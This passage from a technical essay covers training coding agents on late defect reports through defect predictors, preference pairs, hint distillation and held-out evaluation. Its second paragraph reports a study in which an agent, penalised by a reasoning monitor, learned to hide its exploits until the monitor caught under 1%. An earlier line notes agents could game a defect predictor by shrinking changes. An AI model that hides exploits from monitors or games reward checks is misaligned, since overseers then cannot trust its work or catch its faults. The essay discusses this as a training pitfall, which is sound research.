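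A reward also gives the agent a reason to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Patel and colleagues note that earlier defect predictors rely on features such as the size of a change and the files it touches. An agent could lower a change's predicted risk by editing fewer lines, for example by leaving the idempotency key out of the checkout change.

Lu and colleagues saw this happen with a language model that monitored the agent's reasoning and code for exploits. When they penalised the runs it flagged, the agent learned to disguise its exploits, and the share the monitor caught fell below 1% after 67 updates. A monitor that read only the code, without comments or reasoning, remained effective. A defect predictor should likewise judge what the code does and ignore the agent's account of it. Wang and colleagues used their critic to choose among finished attempts and select training examples, not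 as a reward in reinforcement learning, so they didn't test it under this pressure.

False alarms are another problem because most changes are sound. Suppose 5% of changes are defective, and a predictor flags 60% of those but also 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 30 defective ones and 190 sound ones, so only 14% of its warnings are right. As with wrongly traced defects, these errors do the most harm when they are concentrated in one kind of change. If most false alarms concern payment code, for example, the agent learns to avoid that code.

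### Using the fix as an example

Unlike a penalty, the developer's repair shows the agent what it should have done. Supervised fine-tuning can train the model to reproduce a good example by raising the probability of its tokens. But the day-43 repair is a poor example as it stands, because it responds to a complaint about double charges rather than the original request, and it starts from code that two colleagues have edited. The developer also left no trajectory for the agent to imitate. The team would have to add the key to the day-0 change and pair the result with the original request.

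Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that selecting training examples by their real outcome can help. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 3,673 segments whose code had all survived to the merge. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training on the same number of segments chosen by the critic gave 47.8%, and training on random ones gave 46.2%. Selecting by observed outcome therefore worked better than selecting by predicted outcome, but only by 13 tasks. The examples were agents' own runs, and some probably contained defects that surfaced later.

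A preference pair uses both versions, with the corrected change as the better half and the original as the worse one. In direct preference optimisation, a common training method, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)\big)$$

where $\Delta^+$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the corrected change, $\Delta^-$ is the same quantity for the faulty one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Both differences are measured from a frozen copy of the current policy, so the trainer needs no probabilities from day 0.

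This loss avoids some of the damage that a direct penalty does. If the two versions share the same opening lines, those lines cancel exactly, so training doesn't make the retry loop less likely merely because the faulty change contained it. The push also weakens as the difference $\Delta^+-\Delta^-$ grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its strength starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the difference reaches 20.

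The difference can also reach 20 if the log-probability of the corrected change falls by 10 while that of the faulty one falls by 30. The model then prefers the corrected version but is less likely to write either. The loss also doesn't stay small when the flaw has already gone. The push starts at 0.5 even if the current policy almost always includes a key, because it depends on changes during training, not on how common the mistake is now.

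The two versions of the code in a pair should differ only in the change that fixes the defect. The day-43 repair also reduced the number of retries, so a pair made directly from the old and new code would teach the agent that fewer retries are better. It should often be possible to keep the difference small, since the repairs in Patel and colleagues' tasks changed a median of 15 lines. Someone still has to check that the repair is complete, because a bad fix would teach the agent another mistake.

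### Giving the model a hint

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with short written hints. During a run, the model might call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error and carry on. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the faulty message and recorded how the model's token probabilities changed. The model with the hint acted as a teacher, and Cursor trained the model without the hint to move towards the teacher's probabilities. This training applied only to the faulty message and ran alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

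For the checkout, the hint could be "The card may have been charged even if no reply arrives." In the earlier example, the current model nearly always closes the payment call without adding a key. With the hint, the same model's probabilities might be 10% for closing the call, 88% for adding a key and 2% for adding a time limit. The table compares one unit step towards these probabilities with one unit step of the direct penalty.

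| Next token | Before | After a direct penalty | After a step towards the hinted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the call | 95% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Add a key | 3% | 3.2% | 14.1% |
| Add a time limit | 2% | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The hint works better here because it specifies what should replace the closing bracket. If the current model already adds keys, the hint barely changes its probabilities, so the update is close to zero. Training on a rebuilt task also largely stops by itself once the flaw is gone.

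Ideally, the team applies the hint to a new run by the current policy in the restored snapshot. If the snapshot no longer works, the team could insert the hint into the stored text of the day-0 run and compare the current model's probabilities with and without the hint. This comparison doesn't require the old probabilities, but it trains the model in a situation it may no longer reach.

Several related methods generate the hints automatically. *OPRD* (2026), a method for coding agents, writes reminders after a failed run and shows them only to the teacher. The teacher scores the tokens the current model wrote, and training covers all of the model's tokens in the failed run, not only those in the faulty message. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) has the model find the faulty step itself. For programming-contest problems, it supplies the test results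 and the official explanation of the solution.

A model's own diagnosis is often poor. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), about a third of the model's hints were wrong or empty. With a late report, a developer can write the hint instead, because they have usually found the cause by the time the fix is ready. The paper's method also used more resources per run than GRPO, although it needed fewer runs.

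Vague hints are less reliable. Patel and colleagues tried telling agents to consider edge cases that the task didn't mention. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks completed without the later defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 17.0% to 13.7%, and the share of original tasks completed fell from 59.9% to 44.8%. A specific hint about lost payment replies should work better than a general warning, but it could still lead the agent to add keys where they serve no purpose. Cursor says it used the method for many behaviours but gives no figures for how much it helped.

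### Keeping the report out of training

A team can also reserve the rebuilt task for evaluating new versions of the model. The team can then check whether the current policy still has the flaw without waiting weeks for users to find it. It can also compare old and new versions fairly, because both are given the same request, code and tests.

The team needs enough attempts to find rare mistakes. If the agent makes an omission in 5% of attempts, eight attempts would often miss it, but sixty without a failure would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%. The team also needs many tasks to compare models across many defects. With 212 tasks and a score near 20%, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 2.7 percentage points.

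An evaluation stops being independent once its answers enter training. If ten customers report the same missing key, putting eight reports into training and two into the evaluation doesn't keep the two sets separate. The team should instead hold back whole types of defect from training. The evaluation should also include tasks where extra caution is wrong, since Patel and colleagues note that their score doesn't penalise unnecessary defensive code.

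### What each use needs

The table includes the weighted direct penalty for comparison.

| Use of the report | Stored probabilities | Working snapshot | Certain blame | Many reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted direct penalty | yes | no | yes | yes, since one changes little |
| Rebuilt task | no | yes | less, if the test fails only after the agent's change | no for one task, yes to change a habit |
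| Defect predictor | no | no | less, if errors don't favour one kind of change | yes, probably thousands |
| Fix as an example or pair | no | no, if the old request and code survive | less, but the fix must be correct | several |
| Written hint | no | yes, for fresh runs | no, but someone must identify the faulty step | probably few |
| Evaluation only | no | yes | no, if the test describes a real fault | one per flaw, many to compare models |

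These uses can be combined. If the checkout snapshot still works, the team can first evaluate the current policy on the rebuilt task. If 60 attempts all include a key, there is little reason to train on the report. If some attempts fail, the same task can supply rewards for training. If all of them fail, the rewards provide no training signal, but a hint can make the key more likely until some attempts succeed.
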